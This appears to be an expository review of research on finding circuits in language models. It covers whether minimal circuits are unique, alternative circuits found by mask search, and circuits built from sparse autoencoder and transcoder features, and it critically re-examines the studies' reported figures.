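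In each of the six models, only one subset passed at the smallest size where any did. That subset had three heads in GPT-2 small and two in each of the others. For those other five models, He and colleagues also tested all 10,296 pairs of each model's 144 heads, and no other pair passed.

This is the best evidence here that a component-level answer can be unique in a trained language model. But it concerns only the smallest set, and the XOR network shows that a network with a unique smallest circuit can also have larger minimal ones. The nodes are whole heads at one position, so the result doesn't show whether the edges between them are unique. The answer also depends on the pass mark, since some of the five models trained from different seeds need two heads at 90% but three at 95%.

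Even a full list of minimal circuits doesn't give the number of pathways the model uses. The ten equal contributions above produce 45 circuits, but these all come from one sum that includes every component. The OR with parallel routes has two working pathways but only one circuit if the researcher requires completeness, because a complete circuit has to contain both pathways.

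## Evidence of several circuits per task in language models

Two papers from 2026 looked for alternative circuits in trained language models, and both found many. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* interprets them as different mechanisms for the same task, while Bayat Makou and colleagues interpret theirs as different outlines of one mechanism.

### A search that avoids its own earlier answer

Running a search twice from different random starts shows how much its results vary, but not how different two good circuits can be. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* therefore adds a penalty to DiscoGP, the method that learns a mask for every edge. Once one run has found a set of edges R, the next run minimises DiscoGP's usual loss plus a constant times

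L_overlap = (1/|E|) Σ σ(lₑ), summed over the edges e in R

Here |E| is the number of edges in the whole graph, and σ(lₑ) is the quantity DiscoGP already uses to penalise open masks. An edge of R with l = 2 adds 0.88/|E| to the loss, while one with l = −2 adds 0.12/|E|. The search can still reuse an edge from R, but only if the edge improves the other loss terms by more than the penalty.

On IOI in GPT-2 small, this produced two sheaves (subgraphs that still perform the task when every other edge is set to zero). Sheaf A has 1,158 edges and sheaf B has 1,289. Both are 100% accurate, and they share 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. Two runs without the penalty overlapped by 18.5%. The paper calls 4.1% close to chance, which is slightly too strong, because two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 of the graph's 32,491 edges, roughly half as many as A and B share.

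The result also holds on eight benchmarks besides IOI, where the two sheaves overlapped by 5.1% to 11.0% and every sheaf was at least 91.3% accurate. One benchmark involves completing Python documentation, and the others test grammar, such as choosing "herself" over "himself" after "Margaret is describing".

The two IOI sheaves overlap much more in their nodes (64%) than in their edges. But each sheaf uses around 70% of all the nodes, and two random selections of that size would overlap by 54%.

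### What twenty sheaves have in common

Twenty runs with the penalty produced IOI sheaves that averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy. Together the sheaves used 7,382 different edges, and only 11 appeared in all twenty. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* concludes that the runs don't converge on a common core.

The numbers don't support that conclusion very well. Adding sets can never enlarge an intersection, so a small one is expected. If the runs had picked their edges at random, they would have used about 14,300 different edges in total, and the chance of even one edge appearing in all twenty runs would be practically zero. With only the 11 common edges, the model still gets more than 90% of the prompts right, so these edges look like a core, though a very small one.

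An exhaustive search within the 11 edges found a sheaf of only three edges that was 86.7% accurate. They form a chain from the token embeddings to the first MLP block, then to the values of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. Removing all three from the sheaves found earlier lowered their average accuracy to 52.3%, about chance. With all three excluded from the search, DiscoGP found no sheaf for IOI with an accuracy above 80%.

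The paper nevertheless argues that none of the three edges is indispensable, partly because cutting any single one from the otherwise intact model leaves accuracy at 99.8% or higher. Cutting any two lowers it to about 31%. This is odd for a chain, since cutting one link should already stop whatever flows along it, so the failure after two cuts must involve more than the chain.

The other evidence comes from splitting the IOI prompts into two halves, one where the right answer is the first name mentioned and one where it is the second. When DiscoGP was run on each half separately, it found accurate sheaves that used none of the three edges and less than 3.5% of the graph. But each half is an easier task than the whole. A subgraph that always copied the first name would be perfect on one half and always wrong on the other, without detecting which name occurs twice. These sheaves could be using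 such a shortcut, in which case they are not alternative circuits for IOI.

### Does masking find mechanisms or make them?

If A and B were parallel routes, as *All Circuits Lead to Rome* argues, removing A should leave B to do the job.

This can be checked with the paper's scores. Removing A leaves the model with 31,333 edges, including 1,193 (93%) of B's 1,289. Although B does the task perfectly, the model without A has an accuracy of 46.2%, slightly worse than guessing. Removing B instead leaves 92% of A and gives an accuracy of 45.8%.

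There are two likely reasons. B may need some of the 96 edges it shares with A, which are removed along with A. Alternatively, the other 30,000 or so edges, which are set to zero when B runs alone, may interfere with B when they are active, as happened in the XOR network. The first explanation has some support, because cutting only the three-edge chain from the full model lowers accuracy to 31.2%. All twenty of the later sheaves contain that chain, so removing any one of them would probably make the rest of the model fail, whatever the sheaf's other edges did. Running B alone without the shared edges would help distinguish the two explanations. Under either explanation, A and B are not independent circuits that can each perform the task when the other is removed.

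The search may also create routes to the right answer that the intact model doesn't use. DiscoGP never changes a weight, but it still has a lot of freedom, because there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ ways to choose 1,158 edges from 32,491 and its loss requires little more than a high probability for the right name.

The three-edge sheaf looks like an example. Head 10.7 is one of Wang and colleagues' negative name movers, so in the full model it lowers the logit of the right answer, "Mary". The sheaf has no edges into the head's queries or keys, so the head should attend to all positions about equally. It would then lower each name's logit in proportion to how often the name occurs. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the logit for "John" would fall further and the sheaf would pick "Mary". This explanation is an inference from the wiring and would need testing. If it is right, the sheaf solves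 IOI by counting names, using a head that normally works against the right answer.

How much the circuits differ also depends on how strict the loss is. On Python documentation, the least similar pair of IOI circuits found with Edge Pruning had an overlap of 0.34 when the loss covered the whole vocabulary and 0.11 when it covered only the correct answer.

ACDC doesn't train masks, yet its circuits still changed with the order of the heads, so learned masks can't be the whole explanation. With the missing edges set to zero, only 14% of an average ACDC circuit appeared in every run. The twenty-run experiment gave similar results on Pythia-160M, where only 39 edges appeared in every IOI sheaf, although those sheaves averaged just 80% accuracy.

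A useful control would be to run the same mask search on a model that never learned the task, such as one with random weights. If that search also found accurate sheaves, a sheaf's accuracy would be poor evidence that the trained model uses it.

### The same task with rarer and commoner words

Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the task fixed and changed only how common the words were. Each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. The model should continue with the target. The researchers sorted words by their frequency in Pythia's training data and used four bands, matched for word length. A fifth, control condition mixed words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models with three fresh samples of words per condition, which gave 75 circuits.

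| Pythia model | Edge overlap, same band | Edge overlap, different bands | Transfer to other bands | Accuracy kept by edges found in all five conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 81% | 71% |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 93% | 67% |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 53% |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 94% | 45% |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97% | 14% |

In every model, circuits from different bands overlap less than circuits from the same band. The difference is statistically reliable but tiny. Two samples of words from the same band give circuits that differ almost as much as circuits from different bands. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in the circuits from all three samples of a band.

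To test whether the differences mattered, the researchers started with the edges common to all five conditions and added edges specific to one band. They measured transfer by dividing the average accuracy gain on the other conditions by the gain on the band itself. In the 1.4B model, these gains were 0.733 and 0.756, so transfer was 97%. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 0.01.

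The paper defines the added edges as those found in only one condition. But in every model, adding them closes the entire gap on the band itself between the common edges and the full circuit, so the test seems to have added all of the band's remaining edges. If so, the test compares whole circuits. It is then good evidence that the circuits are nearly interchangeable, but weaker evidence about the edges found in only one band.

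In the 1.4B model, circuits also transferred better from rarer words to more common ones than the reverse. Circuits from the two rarer bands were 92.1% accurate on the two more common bands, but circuits from the more common bands were only 71.7% accurate on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to size, because the circuits for rare words are larger and contain most of the edges in the others.

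In the larger models, little of what the circuits need is common to all five conditions, as the last column of the table shows, but most of it is common to at least three. In every model above 70M parameters, edges found in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between the edges common to all five and the full circuit.

In the 1.4B model, the edges found in all five conditions (the strict core) have an accuracy of about 12% in edge-level evaluation but about 97% in source-level evaluation. The coarser source-level evaluation alone would have made the strict core seem nearly sufficient.

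The researchers repeated the main tests on subject-verb agreement, where the model must choose between "is" and "are" despite a nearer noun of the opposite number. Transfer was 94% to 99%, and the edges found in most conditions again recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. Circuits for rare words were not consistently larger this time, and the unevenness in transfer reversed in four of the five models, which fits the explanation based on size.

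### A control with two known routes

High transfer would mean little if the tests could not detect a real difference, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token of the prompt determines which rule applies. Under one rule, the model must find an earlier occurrence of the last token and copy the token that followed it. Under the other, it must ignore the rest of the prompt and give an answer from a table memorised in training.

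Seven of the models learned both rules. In six of those, removing the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not the memorised table, and removing the MLP blocks did the opposite. The researchers therefore knew, before searching for any circuits, that the rules used different components.

ACDC's circuits reflected the difference in all six models. Circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.789 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.211, and adding the edges specific to one rule did not help on the other (transfer score −0.056).

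The control shows only that the method can detect two mechanisms when they give different answers, while the dispute is about mechanisms that give the same answer. If a model had two unrelated ways of copying a word, a circuit for either one would copy common and rare words alike, so transfer would be high. The researchers caution that the control is artificial and may not represent competition between mechanisms in a model trained on ordinary text.

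### Many mechanisms or many outlines?

Low edge overlap doesn't distinguish between the two readings, because both predict it. Several mechanisms can each have their own circuit, but a search can also drop different dispensable edges each time it is run on a task that has one mechanism with some redundancy. The counting argument in the previous section also predicts low overlap.

The readings differ over what the circuits should have in common. For the copying task, the evidence favours one mechanism. The edges found in most conditions are enough to produce nearly all of the model's performance on the task, and the heads involved are the expected ones. In Pythia-1B, the core found in all conditions includes every head that Bayat Makou and colleagues labelled an induction head. In Pythia-410M, it includes seven of the eight.

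They also swapped the residual stream at the last token between prompts from different bands. In models above 70M, the output followed the swapped-in prompt at least 94% of the time, and swaps within a band gave almost the same result. This evidence is limited because the swap worked best in late layers, such as layer 23 of 24 in the 410M model, where the stream may already contain the answer. The result may show only that the model represents its answers in the same way across bands, however it found them.

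For IOI, the small common core and the failure of the model without A are both evidence against separate mechanisms. The copying task shows that the intersection of twenty sheaves is a poor measure of what they share. Counting the edges that appear in most of the sheaves, and running only those edges, would better test whether the sheaves are variations on one circuit.

None of this rules out several pathways inside the model. Bayat Makou and colleagues say their results directly support the claims that circuit searches are unstable and that minimal circuits are not unique, but are only consistent with the model having independent pathways. Showing that such pathways exist would require removing several circuits in a targeted way. Their evidence comes from one family of models and two simple tasks. They leave open whether circuits made of features would be less ambiguous.

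### Circuits that don't belong to one task

Both readings assume that a circuit is specific to its task. Li and Subramani give reasons to doubt this for circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks, because removing another task's circuit hurt performance on a task nearly as much as removing the task's own. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six of their tasks, which range from addition to school science questions. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One head mostly attended to the token that marks the start of the text, and the other two attended to whatever tokens mattered for the task.

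For each pair of tasks, they also separated the components found in both circuits from those found in only one. Removing the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. Without the components exclusive to addition, the model lost 95% of its accuracy on addition and an average of 25% on the other tasks.

When the circuits consisted of individual neurons instead, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by 27 to 29 percentage points more than removing another task's, depending on how Li and Subramani scored the neurons. But these circuits varied widely between prompts. The neurons that appeared in the circuits for at least half of a task's prompts typically made up only 4% or 5% of the circuit for any one prompt.

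This complicates the search for a common core. When several component circuits for a task overlap, some of the components they share may be ones the model needs for almost any text. The copying core includes induction heads, which suggests that not all of its components are this general, but overlap between runs doesn't by itself show that a circuit explains the task.

### Tasks that hide several mechanisms

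The opposite problem arises when a model handles different examples of one task in different ways. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) began *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* by showing that a standard search wouldn't reveal these differences. They used EAP-IG to find circuits with 5% of the edges in Llama-3.1-8B for two tasks, addition and entity binding. In entity binding, the model reads which object is in which box and then has to name the object in a given box.

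| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixed prompts works on both tasks, although neither separate circuit works on the other task. Of its edges, 28% appear in both separate circuits, 15% only in the one for addition, 55% only in the one for entity binding, and 2% in neither. It is mostly the two separate circuits combined, but this can't be inferred from its faithfulness.

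Rai and colleagues then looked for the same thing within single tasks. They wrote variants that kept the task but changed its difficulty, grammar or vocabulary, such as IOI with three people instead of two, and tested each variant's circuit on the other variants. Across three models and 136 pairs of variants, each circuit worked on the other variant's prompts in 43 pairs. Only one circuit did in 86 pairs, and neither did in 7.

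Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so these totals mostly describe that task. Some of its failures were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for retrieving the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts but 0.27 on prompts asking about the eighth. When only one of two circuits fails on the other's prompts, the result is harder to interpret than when both fail, because one mechanism may include the other. Differences in circuit size can't explain these one-way failures, because the circuits compared had the same number of edges.

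Sequence completion was the exception, with all nine pairs transferring in both directions, compared with only 3 of 21 in IOI. It is essentially the copying task that Bayat Makou and colleagues used, so they may have picked a task unusually likely to have one mechanism. The two studies also varied different things. Changing how common the words are doesn't change the prompt's structure, whereas adding a third person or moving the queried object changes what the model has to compute.

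In the 136 comparisons, Rai and colleagues counted a failure only if it exceeded the sampling error in the test prompts, but this didn't account for differences between repeated searches. Those differences may explain some of the smaller failures, but they are unlikely to explain a fall from 0.93 to 0.27, given how well the copying circuits transferred between samples.

To address this, they proposed grouping the prompts before looking for circuits. For each prompt, they recorded which edges had the largest attribution scores, and a clustering algorithm grouped prompts with similar edges. An ordinary search then found one circuit per group. On mixtures of different tasks, every group contained prompts from only one task, even though the algorithm was not given task labels.

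The method was less reliable within tasks. For the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, it mostly put the two variants in different groups. In four of those pairs, the resulting circuits clearly covered different variants, compared with two when the prompts were grouped at random. For the remaining pairs, the groups were not consistently better than random ones. The researchers also had to set the number of groups within a task themselves, because the algorithm's automatic estimate was too high. So the method can suggest where a task might divide, but it can't yet determine how many mechanisms the task uses.

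## Circuits over sparse autoencoder features

Under the 2020 definition, the nodes of a circuit are features, but Olah and colleagues had no general method for finding features spread over several neurons. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt at such a method: a small network that learns a list of features from a larger network's activations, without labels. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) built language model circuits whose nodes are mostly features learned by SAEs.

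### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes an activation vector x, such as the residual stream after some layer, and rewrites it as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long list. An encoder computes how active each feature is, and a decoder adds up the features' directions in those proportions:

f = ReLU(W_E(x − b_D) + b_E)

x̂ = W_D f + b_D

The vector f has one activation per feature, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. The columns of W_D are the features' directions, each of length 1, and b_E and b_D are constants. The dictionary, or list of features, has many more entries than x has dimensions. The SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained for Pythia-70M have 64 features for each dimension of x.

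Training adjusts both matrices and both constants to minimise a loss such as

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the squared distance between x and its reconstruction. The second is the sum of the feature activations, multiplied by a constant λ. Without this second term, the SAE could reconstruct x by using thousands of features at once, and none of them would need to be interpretable. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction.

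Suppose x has two dimensions and the SAE has four features, pointing right (1, 0), up (0, 1), left (−1, 0) and down (0, −1). The encoder takes the dot product of x with each of these directions, b_D is zero, and b_E subtracts 0.5 from each dot product. For x = (3, 1), the dot products are 3, 1, −3 and −1. Subtracting 0.5 and applying ReLU gives activations of 2.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, so the reconstruction is (2.5, 0.5), which differs from x by (0.5, 0.5). The squared error is 0.5 and the activations sum to 3, so with λ = 0.1 the loss is 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8.

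Other SAEs select their active features differently. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, which fixes the number of active features without a penalty. In the example, a TopK SAE with k = 1 would keep only the 2.5. JumpReLU, as Li and Subramani describe it, sets values below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. With thresholds of 0.8 and no subtraction, it would keep the 3 and the 1 in full, and the reconstruction would be exact.

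The penalty also influences which features the SAE learns. The penalty is 3 + 4 = 7 if the SAE builds the vector (3, 4) from "right" and "up", but only 5 if it uses a single feature along (0.6, 0.8). Both reconstructions are exact. If such vectors are common, training favours the combined feature, whether or not the model itself uses the combination as a single unit.

### Making the features part of the model

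An SAE's reconstruction is only approximate, so replacing x with x̂ would change the model's output. Marks and colleagues kept the part that the SAE misses:

x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x)vᵢ + b + ε(x)

Here vᵢ is the direction of feature i, b is the decoder's constant, and ε(x) is the error, x − x̂. In the example, (3, 1) = 2.5 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 1) + (0.5, 0.5). This is the kind of rewriting Sachan proposed, but with thousands of directions instead of one. Marks and colleagues applied it to the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream in every layer. The rewritten model gives exactly the same output as the original, but its graph has a node for each feature and each error at every token position.

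The next step is to estimate how much each node matters. The measure is the usual effect of activation patching, which Marks and colleagues call the indirect effect of a node a on a metric m:

IE(m; a) = m(x_clean | do(a = a_patch)) − m(x_clean)

The "do" marks the patched value. For example, the clean prompt could be "The teacher" and the second prompt "The teachers", where m is the log probability of "are" minus that of "is".

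Measuring this exactly takes a separate run for every node. The public SAEs for the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, part of a collection called Gemma Scope, have 425,984 features in the size that Li and Subramani used. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes the cost of such interventions on SAE features as impractical and proposes sparse regression instead. Marks and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients, with versions of EAP and EAP-IG that score nodes:

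IE_atp = ∇ₐm(a_clean) · (a_patch − a_clean)

IE_ig = (1/N) Σ_α ∇ₐm(αa_clean + (1 − α)a_patch) · (a_patch − a_clean)

If a feature for plural nouns has a value of 0 on "The teacher" and 2 on "The teachers", and the gradient is 0.7, the first formula (attribution patching) gives an effect of 1.4 in favour of "are". Marks and colleagues preferred the second formula (integrated gradients, with N = 10) because attribution patching gave scores that were too low in the first MLP block and the early residual stream. The second formula blends the values of the node being scored, whereas EAP-IG blends the model's inputs, so the second formula can't score a node and another node downstream of it in the same pass.

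Sparsity makes the search easier, since a feature inactive on both prompts has an effect of exactly zero. In Li and Subramani's experiments, only about 10,700 to 31,100 of the 425,984 features had a nonzero score on any one pair of prompts.

Marks and colleagues then averaged each node's score over the dataset and kept the nodes whose average was larger in size than a threshold T_N. They scored an edge from u to a later node d by

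∇_d m · ∇_u d · (u_patch − u_clean)

where ∇_u d is computed with every node between u and d held fixed, so that the score covers only the direct connection. A second threshold, T_E, determines which edges stay.

When averaging effects over templated prompts, they treated the same feature at two token positions as two nodes. For ordinary text, they summed each feature's effects over all positions before averaging, so it appeared in the circuit only once. If a prompt had no partner, they set a_patch to zero.

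Averaging can hide features that matter on only a few prompts. A feature with an effect of 0.5 on one prompt in ten, and no effect on the others, has an average effect of 0.05. A threshold of 0.1 removes it, even if it determines the answer on the prompts where it has an effect.

### What comes back from the 2020 definition

As in *Zoom In*, a node in these circuits is a direction that is supposed to represent one property of the input, and an edge between two features has a single number. But researchers no longer have to understand the features before selecting them. Marks and colleagues selected features by their scores, then labeled each one based on the texts that activate it.

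Edges also differ here. Each one is an estimated effect on one metric, averaged over one dataset, rather than a fixed weight, and it is in the circuit only if it exceeds a threshold. These choices all come from the component definition, so a feature circuit depends on a task just as the IOI circuit does.

A feature circuit also depends on the sparse autoencoder's dictionary, which component circuits don't need. The dictionary is trained separately, and training it again from a different seed can give different features.

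### Subject-verb agreement

Marks and colleagues tested the method on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B with four kinds of sentence in which the verb has to agree with the subject:

- Simple: "The parents", followed by "are" and not "is".
- Within a relative clause: "The athlete that the managers", followed by "like".
- Across a relative clause: "The athlete that the managers like", followed by "does".
- Across a prepositional phrase: "The secretaries near the cars", followed by "have".

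The two prompts in each pair differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural. For comparison, the researchers ran the same procedure on neurons instead of features. They measured faithfulness on the same scale as Hanna and colleagues, but with mean ablation rather than corrupted prompts. To measure completeness, they removed the circuit and measured the faithfulness of what was left, which should ideally be 0.

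| | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes in a feature circuit that recovers most of the performance | About 100 | About 500 |
| Neurons needed to recover half | About 1,500 | About 50,000 |
| Feature-circuit nodes to remove before performance disappears | A few | A few |
| Neurons to remove before performance disappears | Hundreds | Thousands |

Features score much better than neurons here, but the comparison is not quite fair. Some of the nodes in a feature circuit are error nodes, and each of those is a whole vector, whereas a neuron is a single number. The researchers acknowledge this and also plotted results without the error nodes. They left the first third of the circuit out of the evaluation because early nodes respond to particular words and the test sentences used different ones. The scores therefore don't measure whether the early part of a circuit is right.

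The neuron baseline may have been weak too. Marks and colleagues used "neuron" for any coordinate of a layer's activations, including the arbitrary coordinates of the residual stream. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that circuits made of MLP activations perform as well as SAE circuits of the same sparsity. If that holds generally, small circuits are not a good reason to prefer SAE features, and the features' remaining advantage would be that they are easier to interpret. Crowdworkers rated the Pythia features as significantly more interpretable than neurons.

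### The circuits that people actually read

A person can't label 500 nodes for every task, so Marks and colleagues raised the threshold until the circuits were small enough to annotate. For agreement across a relative clause, this left 86 nodes in Pythia-70M and 223 in Gemma-2-2B. Both circuits have a faithfulness of 0.21.

The labelled features suggest a sensible algorithm with two pathways. In one, early features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and later features promote the matching verb forms. In the other, features that detect the clause's boundaries help move the subject's number to the end of the clause, where the model needs it. Gemma-2-2B also has features that stay active throughout a noun phrase and track its number.

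A faithfulness of 0.21 means that these circuits recover about a fifth of the performance. The algorithm may still correctly describe the most influential features, but the experiment can't show that the rest of the performance comes from the same algorithm. Nobody explained the larger circuits, which recover most of the performance.

In both models, the circuits for agreement across a relative clause and across a prepositional phrase shared over 85% of their features, which suggests that the models treat the two constructions as nearly the same task. These circuits overlapped less with those for the two simpler constructions.

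Marks and colleagues also produced thousands of circuits automatically, by grouping pieces of text on which Pythia-70M seemed to be doing similar things. In one group, the next word was always "to". The circuit for this group contained two mechanisms, one for words that "to" can follow directly ("They were excited to") and one for objects that come before it ("They asked us to"). Both affected the output but did not fully merge. This division was not obvious from the texts. However, Shi and colleagues point out that nobody has evaluated the full set of circuits.

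### Removing gender from a classifier

The best evidence that the features are useful comes from an editing experiment. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on top of each model to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier mostly learned gender instead of profession.

They then found a feature circuit for the classifier, which had 67 features in Pythia-70M and 46 in Gemma-2-2B. A person read the features and judged 55 and 43 of them, respectively, to be irrelevant to profession. Many detected gendered pronouns or names. Setting these irrelevant features to zero is the main step of a method called SHIFT. The researchers could then retrain the classifier on the same biased data, using the edited model. The table gives accuracy on biographies with equal numbers of male and female professors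 and nurses. "Worst" is the lowest accuracy among those four groups.

| Classifier | Pythia-70M, overall | Pythia-70M, worst | Gemma-2-2B, overall | Gemma-2-2B, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 61.9% | 24.4% | 67.7% | 18.2% |
| Random features removed | 61.8% | 24.4% | 67.3% | 18.0% |
| Irrelevant features removed | 88.5% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 92.9% |
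| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 93.1% |

After editing and retraining, the classifiers were almost as good as ones trained on balanced data. Removing the same number of random features had no effect. Removing neurons worked much less well, even when the researchers used the balanced data to choose the ones most involved in predicting gender. With those neurons removed, accuracy on the worst group was 41.5% in Pythia-70M and 5.6% in Gemma-2-2B.

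Shi and colleagues list several limits. The experiment covers one dataset and one unwanted signal, and the person judging the features knew the task. Marks and colleagues also did not compare SHIFT with the obvious alternative of removing a gender direction found from labelled examples. A simpler method that classifies biographies by their similarity to hand-chosen keywords reached 86.7% on the worst group in Gemma-2-2B, well above SHIFT without retraining, but only 67.7% in Pythia-70M.

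The result is stronger evidence for the circuit's nodes than for its edges. The edit uses only the list of features, so it would have been the same if every edge had been wrong. The edit also doesn't require the circuit to be unique, because removing gender only requires finding enough of the features that carry it.

### How much rests on error nodes

An error node makes the rewritten model match the original exactly, but nobody knows what the node represents. In the 2024 version of their paper, Marks and colleagues reported that the errors accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance of the activations in Pythia-70M. Li and Subramani found that the share in Gemma-2-2B ranged from 6% after the first layer to 53% at layer 22 on their task prompts.

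A small error can still have a large effect. In the example with x = (3, 1), the error (0.5, 0.5) has only 5% of the squared length of x. But a later component that reads along (0, 1) gets 0.5 from the "up" feature and 0.5 from the error, so the features explain only half of what it reads.

Something similar seems to happen in the agreement circuits. When Marks and colleagues removed the residual stream's error nodes, performance fell severely, and adding more features couldn't fully restore it. Removing the error nodes of the attention and MLP outputs did less harm. These results don't prove that the errors contain information about the subject, because part of the damage may come from giving later layers unfamiliar inputs, a problem Li and Janson warned about for ablation in general. But Shi and colleagues cite evidence that the errors aren't just noise, since they are partly predictable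 and dictionaries of different sizes have large errors in similar contexts.

Better SAEs may reduce the problem. Marks and colleagues noticed that error nodes generally accounted for less of the total effect in circuits built from better dictionaries. But as long as that share is substantial, a feature circuit is partly a component circuit, because an error node, like an attention head, is defined by its place in the architecture and can do several things at once. Two separate mechanisms could run through the same error node, and the graph would show only one mechanism.

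### A circuit that misses the letter E

Averaging feature scores over many prompts can affect which features a circuit includes, as a spelling task shows. In one experiment, Gemma-2-2B was given a few examples such as "Mirth has the first letter: M" and then had to give the first letter of a word that starts with E. The score for each feature in the layer-5 residual stream was its contribution to the difference between the logit of "E" and the average logit of the other letters. Over 5,000 prompts, two features had average scores about ten times as high as any other. A small circuit for the task would probably include only those two.

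On about 20% of the prompts, however, including the one for the word "Env", a feature other than these two had the highest score. These other features weren't near-copies of the main two, since only 6% of them had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with either one, compared with nearly a quarter of all features in the dictionary. The experiment counted a failure whenever the circuit lacked the top feature, so it doesn't measure how often the circuit would name the wrong letter. It covers only one layer and one letter.

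One possible cause is absorption, which Shi and colleagues explain using work by Chanin and colleagues. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for words that start with S and another, in a perpendicular direction, for the word "short". On "short", both would be active with a value of 1, for a total penalty of 2. If the second feature instead points halfway between the two directions, it can reconstruct the same vector alone with a value, and therefore a penalty, of only 1.41. The S feature is then inactive on "short", even though the word starts with S.

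Chanin and colleagues found such a case in Gemma-2-2B. A feature that otherwise detects words starting with S fairly well was inactive on "short", where a feature specific to that word was active instead. Setting the "short" feature to zero reduced the correct letter's lead over the average incorrect letter by more than 6 logits, while zeroing any other feature changed the lead by less than 0.5.

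If absorption also causes the failures with E, the model may find the first letter the same way every time, while the dictionary splits that process into different features for different words. The circuits would then vary because of the SAE. Alternatively, the model may have separate ways of spelling different words. The experiment didn't distinguish between these explanations.

### Different prompts, different features

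Li and Subramani measured this variation on a larger scale by using SAE features to repeat their comparison of circuits across prompts, on six tasks in Gemma-2-2B. On average, 17.3% of the nodes in a feature circuit appeared in at least half of the task's circuits, compared with 9.4% for neurons and over 90% for heads and MLP blocks. Most of the difference between features and neurons comes from addition, where the share was 41% for features and 4% for neurons.

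Feature circuits were about as specific to their tasks as neuron circuits. Removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy more than removing another task's circuit did. The difference averaged 28.3% of the model's original accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons. Features and neurons therefore both fix the lack of specificity in component circuits.

On the IOI task, removing the 256 features common to at least half of the prompts left accuracy at 100%. But removing the highest-scoring tenth of the features on each prompt lowered the log probability of the right name by 12 to 20, making that name at least 100,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name differ from prompt to prompt. Because of this low overlap, a circuit built from the shared features would leave out the ones that pick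 out the name.

A prompt about Mary and a prompt about Anna may well need different features for the names, even if the model follows the same steps in both. Variation across prompts therefore doesn't establish that a task has more than one circuit. Showing non-uniqueness would take two different feature circuits for the same prompts.

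## Circuits over transcoder features

An SAE splits the model's activations into features, but the MLP blocks still compute one activation from another. An edge between SAE features on either side of an MLP block therefore runs through thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. A transcoder replaces the block with features, so no neurons are left between one feature and the next.

### The nonlinearity between SAE features

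Suppose u and v are SAE features before an MLP block. One neuron in the block computes h = ReLU(u + v − 1.5), and a later feature takes h as input. If u and v are both 1, raising u slightly raises h by the same amount, so the edge from u has a gradient of 1. If u is 1 and v is 0, the neuron is off and the gradient is 0. The strength of the edge from u therefore depends on what else is in the prompt. A typical SAE feature combines many such neurons.

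Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, use surnames to illustrate the problem. Patching on one prompt may show that a feature for Polish surnames activates some feature after the block, but not whether English surnames would do the same, or whether the Polish feature would have this effect on another prompt. Averaging over many prompts would hide such differences.

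### A fixed weight times an activation

A transcoder learns to predict an MLP block's output from its input x:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

The training loss is

L = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

A transcoder differs from an SAE only in its target, which is the block's output instead of the transcoder's own input. Each feature has an encoder vector (a row of W_enc), which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector (a column of W_dec), which it adds to the residual stream. In the example above, a transcoder could learn the feature z = ReLU(u + v − 1.5). The nonlinearity is then inside a node, and u always contributes u to the ReLU's input.

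For two transcoder features at the same token position, the contribution of the earlier feature i to the later feature j is

zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

where dᵢ is the decoder vector of i and eⱼ is the encoder vector of j. Only the activation zᵢ depends on the prompt. If dᵢ = (2, 0) and eⱼ = (0.6, 0.8), the weight is 1.2 on every prompt. A prompt on which zᵢ is 3 gives a contribution of 3.6, and one on which it is 1 gives 1.2. Edges that run through an attention head also include the head's attention weight, which does vary with the prompt.

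This restores part of the 2020 definition, in which researchers could read an edge's weight without choosing a prompt. To test how much they could learn from the weights, Dunefsky and colleagues tried to work out what some features in GPT-2 small detect. They could see which features were active, but not the text. One feature in layer 8 received input from features whose weights linked them to semicolons, years, surnames and an opening bracket. They guessed that it detects semicolons inside citations, such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", and the texts that activate it most confirmed the guess.

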